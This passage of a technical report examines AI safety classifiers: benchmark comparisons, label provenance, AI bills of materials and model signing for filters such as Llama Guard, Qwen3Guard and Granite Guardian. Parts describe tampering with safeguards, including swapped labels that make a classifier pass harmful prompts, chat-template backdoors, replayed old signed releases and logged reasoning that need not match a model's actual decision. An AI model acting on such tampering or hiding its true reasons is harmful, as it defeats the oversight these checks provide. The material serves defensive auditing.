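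Llama Guard 4 scored much higher on cybersecurity than on the AI Act, with 83.5 against Granite Guardian's 85.0. A difference in policy probably explains much of the gap between its two scores. Meta's list of hazards includes hacking and malicious code but has no category for social scoring, for example, which the AI Act bans. The low AI Act score shows that Llama Guard 4 in this configuration is the wrong choice for a company that wants to filter AI Act violations, but it is weak evidence of how well the model detects the hazards on Meta's list.

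The AI Act score also fell between versions, from 47.8 for Llama Guard 2. Kang and colleagues observe that newer versions in a series can cover more risks while getting worse at common ones. Language models wrote the test examples, so real requests may be easier or harder. Two of the researchers list an affiliation with the company Virtue AI.

A second comparison, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models. It tested 18 safeguards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57 percent of which were unsafe. It also tested the safeguards on four models' answers to those prompts and on the reasoning that preceded the answers. Two of the four models had been altered so that they would no longer refuse. Three other language models labeled everything by majority vote, and people intervened only where no model in the majority could quote a passage that supported its label.

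On prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 87.0. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5, and the two ShieldGemma models scored 49.4 and 60.5. All three did worse than a filter that flags every prompt, which would have scored about 73 on this mix. Granite Guardian was not among the 18. When the safeguards judged reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher than Qwen3Guard, at 79.6 to 75.7.

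In TRACE, ShieldGemma's errors were mainly flags on safe content, while in Poly-Guard its smallest version caught none of the AI Act violations. Someone who read only one of these studies would probably misjudge whether ShieldGemma is too strict or too lax.

YuFeng-XGuard scored best on answers and reasoning in TRACE. The unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, a dataset that shares several authors with YuFeng-XGuard. One of the three labeling models and two of the four models that wrote the answers belonged to the Qwen family, which may have helped Qwen3Guard. These connections don't show that the results are wrong, but a safeguard may have an advantage on data from some of its own developers or from models in the same family.

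Wu and colleagues also checked whether the explanations that some safeguards give mention the passages that the labeling models had quoted. The word overlap was low, at about 10 to 13 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard. This is weak evidence, because a correct explanation in different words would also score badly. But OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content that does not match the policy it received, so an auditor should not treat the logged reasoning as proof of why the model made a decision.

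Training on a benchmark's own labels removes most of the differences between models' scores. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabeled 32,460 samples from nine public datasets under one list of 15 kinds of harm. Before further training, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 80.2, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 had 25.2. The researchers then fine-tuned eight safeguards, including these two, on part of the collection. All eight scored between 89.8 and 91.4 on the rest, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 rose to 89.9.

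Even the weakest model could learn the labels, so most of the original 55-point gap came from how well each model's existing policy and output matched the benchmark. The fine-tuned Qwen3Guard and the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored within a point of each other on the sources used in training. On two datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, Qwen3Guard fell to 36.9, while Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1.

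Across the three studies, the smallest ShieldGemma scored 75 on the relabeled collection, 49 on TRACE's prompts and 0 on the AI Act. It scored 5 points higher than the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on the relabeled collection and 24 points lower on TRACE's prompts. Some results are more consistent. The larger Qwen3Guard models did well in both studies that included them. Granite Guardian did well in Poly-Guard and, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, took the top three places in GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets assembled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. But those GuardBench results are for versions 3.0 to 3.2, and none of the three studies tested all five families together, so the results do not establish an overall winner.

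### Labels inherited from other models

Safeguards increasingly learn from labels that other models produced, and a model card may not reveal this. Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 does not say who labeled its training data, but it does say that the data included material from an earlier image safeguard. The documentation for that safeguard, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, says the labels came from people or from Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model. If Llama 3.1 regularly mistook a certain kind of scam for harmless text, Llama Guard 4 may have learned the same mistake, and an auditor would have to read both cards to suspect it.

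The Qwen Team combined votes from several Qwen models to label its data. The combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a sample that people had labeled. Voting can correct a mistake that one model makes alone, but not one that they all make, and models from one family are likely to share some mistakes. If half of the 1.19 million samples were unsafe, models labeled all of them, and recall was 90 percent, about 60,000 unsafe samples would be labeled "safe". The team later used another Qwen model to correct errors, which improved average scores by about one point or less.

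*Granite Guardian* reports that IBM first had annotators at the company DataForce label 7,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and that the researchers measured how often the annotators agreed. Early versions of the safeguard, trained on the first batch of labels, then labeled more examples. This is cheaper than hiring more annotators, but it can feed the early versions' mistakes back into the training data.

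Errors can also pass from one project to another. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small safeguard that reuses labels from the training data of WildGuard, an older safeguard, without changing them. GPT-4.1 added the type of harm only to examples already labeled "unsafe", so this step could not detect harmful examples that the earlier labelers had marked safe throughout. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. A model relabeled public datasets with 1.9 million raw samples, and the researchers compared its safety labels with the original ones. They marked an example as borderline when repeated votes split two to one.

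These checks matter because models often disagree. In the relabeling by Mo and colleagues, three models from different companies gave exactly the same label and categories to 20,133 of the 32,460 samples (62 percent), and human annotators decided the rest. A maker that relied on any one of the three models would have trained a somewhat different filter.

License terms can also carry over from models and datasets to the safeguards built with them. Under the Llama 4 license, anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. On a plain reading, a label written by Llama 4 is an output, so the rule would apply even to a safeguard that contains none of Meta's weights. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* is the more familiar case, a safeguard built directly on Llama 3.1 whose name begins with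 "Llama". The S-Eval dataset has a noncommercial license that extends to adaptations, and TRACE, which reuses S-Eval's prompts, has the same license. A company that wants to train a commercial safeguard on either dataset needs to know where the examples came from, even if it never copies a model.

### The minimum record of a test

A maker can keep its training data private and still publish enough for others to repeat a test. The record needs six items:

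- The hash of the model file. Names are easy to confuse: ShieldGemma 2 is an image model, while ShieldGemma 2B is the smallest text model. A hash settles which file the tester used.
- The prompt template, meaning the fixed text and formatting around the content, together with settings such as reasoning effort. gpt-oss-safeguard needs the harmony format, for example.
- The full policy text. For gpt-oss-safeguard this is the customer's policy. For a safeguard with built-in rules, it is the exact list of categories that the tester switched on.
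- The dataset version, including its labels. Mo and colleagues changed the labels of public datasets, so a score on their copy of BeaverTails is not comparable with one on the original, even for the same texts.
- The threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Llama Guard 3 can return a probability, according to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and the user must choose a cutoff. Harkar, in *What is Granite Guardian?*, gives bands of 0 to 0.3 for low risk, 0.4 to 0.7 for medium and 0.8 to 1.0 for high, which leaves a score of 0.35 or 0.75 without a category. For Qwen3Guard, the record should name the strict or loose mode.
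- The overlap between the test and the training data, with the method used to look for it. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, but lightly edited copies and translations need a looser comparison.

The last item is the hardest for outsiders to supply. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a dataset it had published three years earlier, but did not state whether any of that dataset was in the training data. The Qwen Team describes how it collected its data but mentions no check for overlap with the test sets. Only the maker can search private training data for test items, but it can publish the number of matches and exclude those items from the score. It should also name any public datasets it trained on. The fine-tuning experiment showed that a safeguard can do very well on new examples from a source it was trained on and badly on examples from other sources.

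The tester should also publish the model's output for each item. Two laboratories that get different averages could then find the items they disagree on and see whether the cause was a label, a threshold or a different reading of the policy. The ROOST Model Community, which ROOST launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard, would be a good place to collect these records. OpenAI describes it as a forum where safety practitioners and researchers share evaluation results and feedback on open models. Its members could run the same public dataset under several published policies, which would give prospective users a comparison that OpenAI's internal test cannot provide. If the test data must stay secret, readers would need separate proof that the maker ran the test as described.

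## A bill of materials for a safeguard model: the G7 list and what public models supply

A record of one test covers only a small part of what an auditor needs to know about a safeguard. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of 50 fields for a bill of materials that describes a whole AI system. They call such a bill of materials an SBOM for AI, and researchers usually call it an AIBOM.

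The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group drew up the list between August 2025 and February 2026. The Italian and German agencies led the work and published the list with the agencies of France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, in collaboration with the European Commission. The list fills in the outline from *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by BSI, the German agency, which also hosts an official copy of the list. ANSSI, the French agency, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

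The list is voluntary and, by its own terms, creates no requirements, standards or legislation. It may still affect what suppliers have to provide. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that such voluntary guidance often ends up in contracts, security questionnaires and procurement rules.

### Seven groups of fields

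The G7 fields add to the general baseline for software, which applies because an AI system is also software. The guideline groups these fields into seven clusters. The examples in the table are for the bank's chatbot from the first section.

| Cluster | Fields | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, date, format, tool and signature | The bank's security team wrote the list after the software was built |
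| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Data flows from the gateway to the card filter, the classifier and the main model |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and license | The hash of the prompt classifier's weights |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Data from the model's whole life cycle | Who labeled the classifier's training prompts |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | A link to a list of the server's hardware |
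| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities | Access controls on the gateway |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational figures | The delay that the checks add to each answer |

Several of these fields would help fill gaps in today's model cards. Dataset provenance, for instance, covers where the data came from, how it was collected and labeled and, if it is synthetic, how it was made. If Meta completed this field for Llama Guard 4, an auditor would not have to find a second model card to learn that another language model may have written some of the labels. The field for a model's producer accepts several names, so the entry for a safeguard that NVIDIA built on Meta's Llama 3.1 could list both companies. The general baseline from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, allows only one producer per component.

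The system's list of components is supposed to include every AI model in the system, so a classifier that checks prompts should have its own entry, with its own hash, producer and training data. But the guideline mentions input and output filters only as examples of security controls, so whoever writes the bank's list could enter only "input/output filters" in the field for security controls. An auditor who receives only that phrase should ask for the full entry.

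### Two formats for the same facts

The G7 guideline does not specify a file format. CISA names two widely used ones, SPDX and CycloneDX, and advises organizations to accept any widely used format that programs can process.

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), from the Linux Foundation, consists of a common core and profiles, which are groups of fields for particular purposes such as licensing or security. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added profiles for AI models and for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) describes how an open working group chose the fields over 82 meetings. The group considered 103 candidates and settled on 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets (the paper gives the total as 36). The current international standard for SPDX, from 2021, predates these profiles, but a draft revision at ISO includes them.

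The working group kept the number of required fields small so that real projects would adopt the SPDX format. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the required fields for a model as its supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. SPDX's profile page, *AI*, also requires every model to have a "concluded" license, meaning the one that the record's author believes applies. Limitations and test results are optional, so a valid SPDX record of a toxicity filter could omit its error rate.

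CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and is an Ecma International standard. It has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. Each model is listed as a component, and its entry contains a model card with sections on datasets, benchmarks, limitations and performance tradeoffs. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying a model by a package URL, a standard name that can include the repository and the exact revision. The guide also distinguishes the company that built a model from the one that supplies it. In its example, Alibaba Cloud built Qwen-7B and Hugging Face supplies it. A "pedigree" section records which base model the maker started from.

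CycloneDX can also give each quantized file in a repository its own identifier. Quantization makes a model smaller and faster by storing its weights less precisely. A quantized copy of a safeguard may give slightly different scores from the original, so an auditor needs to know which version the customer runs.

The two formats have comparable core capabilities, and Rajbahadur and colleagues observe that the choice usually depends on an organization's priorities. For safeguards, SPDX has one useful extra field, metricDecisionThreshold, which can hold the score cutoff for flagging content. Another SPDX field, *safetyRiskAssessment*, has a misleading name. According to SPDX's documentation, it uses categories from an EU method for general product safety, which differ from those of the EU's AI Act. A favorable entry would not mean that a filter catches most harmful content.

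### The Falconsai image filter in the G7 fields

The table shows how much of the list can be filled in from public documents for Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, a good test because so many people download it. It covers the model and its fine-tuning images, since those are the subjects for which an auditor depends most on the maker. Most of the other fields describe the author of the completed list or the website that runs the filter.

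| G7 field | Entry from public documents |
|---|---|
| Model name | nsfw_image_detection |
| Model identifier | Package URL of the Hugging Face repository |
| Model version | Identifier of the chosen revision |
| Model timestamp | Date of that revision |
| Model producer | Falcons AI |
| Model description | Detects explicit images; fine-tuned from a Vision Transformer |
| Model hash value | Computed from the downloaded weights |
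| Model hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Model properties | Vision Transformer with about 86 million parameters |
| Model input-output properties | Takes an image; returns "normal" or "nsfw" with a score |
| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning; batch size 16, learning rate 0.00005 |
| Model license | Free for anyone to use |
| Model external references | Model card; listings at Azure and Replicate |
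| Dataset name | Empty |
| Dataset description | Private; used for fine-tuning |
| Dataset content | Images |
| Dataset identifier | Empty |
| Dataset hash | Empty |
| Dataset provenance | Empty |
| Dataset statistical properties | About 80,000 images; number in each class missing |
| Dataset sensitivity | Empty |
| Dataset dependency relationship | Empty |
| Dataset license | Proprietary |

An outsider can put something in all 13 model fields, though some take a little work. For example, the weights take up 343 megabytes, which at four bytes per parameter gives about 86 million parameters. Six of the ten dataset fields stay empty, and only Falcons AI could fill them. A complete list would also need ten fields for ImageNet-21k, the collection used to pretrain the base model, and another ten for the test images, which the model card does not describe.

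In CycloneDX, part of this record would look as follows. REVISION and HASH stand for long strings of letters and digits.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection",
      "version": "REVISION",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection@REVISION",
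      "manufacturer": { "name": "Falcons AI" },
      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "HASH" }
      ],
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "image-classification",
          "architectureFamily": "transformer",
          "datasets": [
            {
              "type": "dataset",
              "description": "About 80,000 proprietary images. Sources, class counts and labeling rules: unknown."
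            }
          ]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            { "type": "accuracy", "value": "0.980375" }
          ]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The word "unknown" follows CISA's baseline, under which authors should state whether they do not know a missing fact or are withholding it. An outsider compiling this record would have to write "unknown", while Falcons AI, which presumably knows where its images came from, would have to mark the same gap "withheld". A customer could tell from the label whether there is any point in asking for the information.

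The extract includes the model's accuracy because CycloneDX has a place for it, but the G7 list has no obvious one. The list's performance cluster has one field for security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and one for operational figures, such as delay and throughput. The speed of Falconsai's test, 52 images per second, would fit the operational field. The 98 percent accuracy would fit the security field only if the author argued that a filter's accuracy is a security metric.

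### Policies, thresholds and error rates

The G7 agencies wrote their list for all kinds of AI systems, with cybersecurity in mind, so it has no separate fields for some of the most important facts about a safeguard.

None of the 50 fields is for the text of the policy that a customer writes for a safeguard such as gpt-oss-safeguard. A bank could solve this by listing its policy as a component. CISA's baseline doesn't require files that are not code, but it allows security-relevant ones such as configuration files, and CycloneDX can list a single file with its own hash. If the bank changed its policy, the hash would no longer match, so the bank would have to issue a new version of its bill of materials.

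The G7 list also omits the decision threshold. Two companies could publish identical G7 entries for the same Qwen3Guard file even if one ran it in strict mode and the other in loose mode. SPDX's threshold field is meant to accompany a metric, so it suits the cutoff the maker used in a test. The customer's setting may differ and belongs in the description of the customer's system.

Error rates by category would probably go in the model description, which has room for known weaknesses. Meta could use it to list the shares of unsafe answers that Llama Guard 4 catches in English and in other languages. People could read this, but a program comparing ten filters could not easily extract the numbers. SPDX's metrics field is better suited to this because it holds name-value pairs and makers can repeat it as needed. They would still have to agree on the names. If one wrote "recall, hate speech" and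 another "hate detection rate", the program would treat them as different metrics.

A bill of materials also cannot show whether a filter is switched on. The G7 field for data flow could record that certain traffic bypasses the classifiers, but only if the person writing the list knows about it. Anthropic did not know that traffic on its contractor platforms was bypassing its classifiers.

Makers can add these facts without waiting for a new edition of the guideline. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its list as a minimum and expects some industries to need more fields. It also considered a field for an AI system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently.

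### What 97,940 generated lists contained

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found that public models in general have gaps like Falconsai's. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, they collected the records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran the OWASP AIBOM Generator on each one. This open-source tool reads a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX list and scores it out of 100.

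The tool sorts the fields into five categories, each with a weight, and calculates

score = P × Σ (fields present in category / all fields in category) × weight of category

where P is a penalty factor for gaps in the fields that the tool treats as critical or important. Two or three missing critical fields cost 10 percent of the score, and four or more cost 20 percent. Five or more missing important fields cost another 5 percent.

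The mean score was 54.31. It can be roughly reconstructed from the category means:

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 |

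A 5 percent penalty reduces 57.0 to 54.2. The reported mean is slightly higher, probably because a few models had enough important fields to avoid the penalty.

The average score of 54 makes the documentation look more complete than it is. That score is less than eight points above the lowest in the sample, 46.6, which the formula gives, after a 5 percent penalty, to a model with the lowest observed value in every category. Nineteen of those 46.6 points are for fields such as the format name and serial number, which have nothing to do with how well the maker documented the model.

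A license appeared in 73 percent of the lists, at least one dataset in 39 percent (38,542 lists), technical limitations in 17 percent, and a safety risk assessment in 10 percent. Nearly every list had a description, but all but 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were placeholders.

Some of these gaps are probably the tool's fault. No list had an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or metrics. Yet Falconsai's card gives an accuracy figure, and its model should have been in the sample because it had far more than 100 downloads. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their results show how much this tool could turn into machine-readable form, which is probably less than the makers had written. The effect on an auditor who relies on automated checks is similar whether the tool or the maker is at fault, but a better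 tool would fill some of the fields without any help from the makers.

The study does not report on safeguards separately. The closest groups are models for classifying text or images, and adding up the published subgroups gives the following shares:

| Group | Models | Dataset declared | Limitations | Safety risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 1,266 | 57% | 36% | 13% |
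| Image classification | 1,082 | 84% | 20% | 4% |
| All models | 97,940 | 39% | 17% | 10% |

Both groups declare their datasets more often than the average model does. But they include classifiers for every purpose, from sorting reviews to recognizing birds, while safeguards built on language models may be counted under text generation. The figures are therefore a rough guide at best, and they may not apply to models that users must accept special terms to download or to models in companies' private collections.

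The score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether it is correct. Even experts can fill in a field wrongly. The CycloneDX guide's own example lists the training approach of Qwen-7B as "supervised" (learning from labeled examples), but it also describes the model as pretrained on web texts, books and code, which is normally "self-supervised" training under the guide's definitions. The generator would count either word as a completed field. It would also count the base model listed in the header of Google's card for ShieldGemma 2, although the card's text named a different one.

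A high score is not evidence that a copy is trustworthy either. The 269 models that shared the top score of 68.7 included ShieldGemma and many quantized copies of well-known models. A copy can inherit nearly all of its documentation from the original, so the score does not show whether the copy's creator changed anything else.

### Why makers leave fields empty

Many fields are missing partly because somebody has to take the time to write them. Fields that a program can copy from a repository are almost always present. A small team that gives away a classifier has little reason to spend a day on documentation that its users have not requested.

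Some makers also have reasons to leave fields empty. The G7 field for dataset provenance includes collection methods such as web crawling, and the field for sensitivity covers personal and copyrighted data. A company that scraped its training images would have to put this in writing, where a plaintiff's lawyer could find it, so leaving the field empty is safer. Trade secrets are another reason. The US Commerce Department originally planned to make importers and manufacturers of certain connected-vehicle technology submit a bill of materials every year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive, according to Morgan Lewis, and the department instead required them to certify that they had checked their supply chains. They must keep supporting documents, which may include a bill of materials, and provide them on request.

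Demand from buyers is uneven. Makers of connected medical devices have to produce a bill of materials because the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to accept an application if the one it contains is deficient. But in January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew memoranda that had required federal agencies to obtain security attestations from their software suppliers. Agencies now decide whether to require attestations based on risk. EU law will also create some demand, through duties covered in a later section.

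The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) explores ways to increase both the supply of these lists and the demand for them. The easiest way to increase supply is to move existing facts into the right fields. IBM and the Qwen Team, for example, have already described how they labeled training data for their safeguards, and either could copy this into a provenance field in an afternoon. For new models, software can automate more of this. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool that writes and signs the list during training.

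A bank that pays for a safeguard can make a completed list a condition of the contract and require an update whenever the model or its data changes. Users of Falcons AI's model can't do this, because the company gives the model away and there is no contract to negotiate. But Microsoft lists the model in its Azure catalog and could refuse to list any filter whose dataset fields are empty. A few large distributors probably have more influence over makers of free models than thousands of individual users do. Distributors could also accept the compromise from the vehicle rule and let makers show sensitive entries only to auditors.

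### Paperwork or a faster response

A skeptic could answer that pressure will only produce more paperwork. The 97,940 descriptions support this view, since nearly all were present but useless. If a distributor demands 50 completed fields, some makers will type something into each one and carry on as before.

Supporters reply that the lists save time after an incident. CISA expects organizations with SBOMs to respond much faster to a new vulnerability, because they can search the lists for the affected component. ANSSI makes the same case for AI systems. Neither offers measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a company runs 40 image filters and learns that some of them may have been trained on NudeNet, the dataset in which a Canadian charity found abuse images. If every filter's list identified its training data, one search would show which ones were. Without the lists, someone would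 have to read 40 model cards and write to the maker of every filter whose card does not name its data.

With today's lists, if the company's filters were like the average model on Hugging Face, about 16 of the 40 would declare any dataset. The search could settle the matter for those 16 if their declarations were complete, but the other 24 would remain in doubt. CISA's baseline sets a higher standard. A recipient should be able to conclude from a component's absence that a problem with it does not affect them, which is possible only when the list is complete.

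The skeptic's objection therefore applies mostly to free-text fields and much less to identifiers. During an incident, it helps to have the hash of the weights and the exact names of the model, its base model and its datasets, but not a vague paragraph on ethical considerations. A buyer with limited patience should insist on these identifiers first, also because false entries in them are easier to expose. For example, anyone with the file can check in seconds whether it matches the listed hash.

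Identifiers are useful only if someone searches them. The G7 group says an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Responders also need to know that nobody has tampered with the list, so the G7 metadata include a digital signature by the SBOM's author.

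## Signing a safeguard model: the OpenSSF method and IBM's Granite Guardian

Publishers can protect a model by signing it, just as they can sign its bill of materials. The main open method for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and other firms developed within the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for models of any type and size.

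Most models consist of several files. The repository of IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a general-purpose language model, holds four weight files and a dozen smaller ones, 17.6 gigabytes in all. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason why older signing methods are poorly suited to models. OMS instead uses a single signature for the whole set of files.

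### Signing and verifying a directory

The publisher runs a program that does the following:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's directory, for example with the SHA-256 algorithm.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the files with the hash of each one.
3. It signs the manifest. Because the manifest contains every hash, this one signature covers all the files.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature together in a separate file, such as model.sig, which the publisher uploads next to the model.

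The signature file for granite-4.1-8b is 11.1 kilobytes. Signing does not change the model's files, so software that does not support signatures can still load them.

A user who downloads the model runs the same program to verify it. The program checks that the signature is valid for the manifest and that the signer is the one the user expects. It then recomputes the hashes from the user's files and compares them with the manifest. Verification fails if any hash differs. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), users can also check only the files they load, which saves time when a repository offers the same model in several formats.

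Suppose a small company publishes a prompt classifier that consists of three files, and an intruder on the download site swaps the two labels in the configuration file. The table shows what the program finds. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| File | What it does | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Holds the weights, which turn a prompt into two scores | 9c41… | 9c41… |
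| config.json | Assigns the first score to "safe" and the second to "unsafe" | 27be… | e05a… |
| chat_template.jinja | Surrounds the prompt with fixed instructions | b83f… | b83f… |

The weights are still the ones the company trained, but the classifier now passes harmful prompts and blocks harmless ones. Verification fails because of the second row. Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, granite-3.2-2b-instruct. The signed model passed the first check, but after the tester deleted config.json, the same command reported a signature mismatch.

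The intruder could also write the new hash, e05a, into the manifest, but then the company's signature would no longer match the manifest. If he signed the edited manifest with his own key, the signature would be valid and all three hashes would match, so only the check on the signer's identity would reveal the tampering.

An attacker can pass every check in only one way, by putting back last year's release with its genuine signature. If the company has since fixed a serious fault, users get the faulty version and a message that verification succeeded. Users therefore need to know which version to expect as well as which signer, and they can find this in a current bill of materials.

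### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS lets the publisher choose how to prove its identity. The simplest method is a stored key. The publisher signs the model with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives users a matching public key to check the signature. This requires no outside service, and users can detect changes made by anyone who lacks the private key. But a public key doesn't identify its owner, so users must get it from a source they trust. If the publisher posts it on the same page as the model, an intruder can replace both. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything in the publisher's name until users learn of the theft.

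A certificate links a key to a name, and a third party called a certificate authority, such as DigiCert, vouches for that link. A user who has never dealt with the publisher can then rely on the authority's checks. The private key can still be stolen, and the authority can make mistakes. Publishers can also issue certificates to themselves, but then nobody else vouches for the name.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys, which can be stolen. The software creates a new key for each signing. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing and its time in a public transparency log, so a user can confirm years later that the signing took place before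 the certificate expired.

This method depends on the security of the login, because anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner. The log is only a partial remedy. It records a signature by an intruder or a rogue insider without blocking it, and the company finds out only if someone there searches the log for signatures in its name. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to ensure that a rogue insider cannot release models under the company's name.

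None of the three methods detects tampering that occurs before signing, such as the extra line in the card-masking package. Google (2025) recommends signing models during training, but its guarantee depends on nobody having compromised the training infrastructure.

### Templates and configuration files

A model's small files need to be protected as carefully as its weights because they can also change what the model does. In granite-4.1-8b, the configuration file is 803 bytes, while the weights are 17 gigabytes. A chat template, another small file, is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an altered template can give a model a hidden behavior while the weights stay the same.

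Safeguard models are especially sensitive to such changes because their answers are short. IBM's Granite Guardian receives a criterion, such as a definition of violence, with an instruction to answer "yes" if the text meets it and "no" otherwise. Swapping those two words in the instruction could turn most flags into passes.

A signature on the model would cover that instruction in the examples for Guardian 3.3, but not in those for version 4.1. In IBM's 3.3 examples, the customer's application passes a short name such as "jailbreak", and the chat template supplies the rest. The template is one of the model's files, so a signature over the directory would protect it. In IBM Research's 4.1 examples, the instruction and the full text of the criterion are in the application's code, outside the model's directory. A bank that copied the 4.1 examples would have to protect that code separately, as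 it would a written policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

A maker's signature also stops being useful when someone converts the model to another format, because conversion changes the bytes and the signature no longer matches. Many people run models as GGUF files, which pack the weights and the template into one file, and volunteers rather than the original makers produce many of these. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

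### Which Granite models IBM signs

IBM is one of the few large makers of open models to have adopted signing. When it released Granite 4.0 in 2025, IBM reported that it was signing all of that generation's checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) on Hugging Face. The repository for granite-4.1-8b contains a model.sig file.

It is less clear whether IBM signs Granite Guardian. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* states that "Granite language models" have cryptographic signatures, and mentions the Guardian models separately, as open-source guardrails. The instructions for verifying signatures refer to Granite models by version number and name two special cases, a time-series model and a package called granitelib-core, but do not name Guardian. The model card for Guardian 4.1 and IBM's documentation for the Guardian family do not mention signatures.

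IBM's pages therefore confirm that the main Granite models are signed but do not state whether Guardian is. Guardian may still be signed, since IBM could add a signature file without announcing it. A user can look for model.sig in the file list of the Guardian version she plans to download. If the file is missing, she cannot use the signature on granite-4.1-8b to verify Guardian 4.1, because IBM made Guardian by fine-tuning that model, which changed the weights and therefore the hashes.

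Users verify the main models in one of two ways. For version 4.2 and earlier, IBM's *Signature verification* tells them to download the complete weight files, check that they have not added, removed or changed anything in the directory, and install the model-signing program. They then run a command that names the signature file, the IBM account that should have signed, and IBM's login service. Naming the login service matters because a different service might give the same account name to someone else.

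From version 5.0, IBM uses a DigiCert certificate instead. The user downloads DigiCert's root certificate, which sits at the top of the chain of certificates, and gives it to the program. But the command in IBM's instructions does not name IBM, and DigiCert has many other customers. To confirm that the signature is IBM's, the user has to compare three 64-character certificate fingerprints that the program prints with three on IBM's page. A person in a hurry will probably skip this, and so will a script that looks only for the words "Verification succeeded". Without the comparison, the check shows that nobody has altered the files since someone with a suitable certificate signed them, but not that IBM signed them.

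The switch has another drawback. As Red Hat describes the OMS format, a Sigstore signature includes its transparency log entry, but a signature made with an ordinary certificate includes only the certificate chain. If a thief stole IBM's key and signed a fake Granite 5.0 model, there would be no log entry for IBM to find. But users of the new method no longer depend on Sigstore or on the security of one IBM login. IBM does not explain the change, and it still calls model signing an experimental feature that may change in ways that break existing tools.

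### What the ISO 42001 certificate covers

IBM often mentions its signatures together with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, practices and safeguards an organization uses to develop and run AI, so the certificate has nothing to do with cryptography. According to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, the accredited auditing firm Schellman examined IBM's management system for the Granite language models. The process took less than three months and found no failures to meet the standard.

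The certification gives an auditor useful evidence that IBM has working procedures for matters such as data governance, but it does not test any model. A company could follow certified procedures and still release a classifier that misses half of all harmful prompts. IBM blurred the distinction between certifying procedures and certifying a model when it announced Granite 4.0 as the first open model family to earn the certification, and one of its managers described the largest model as "ISO certified".

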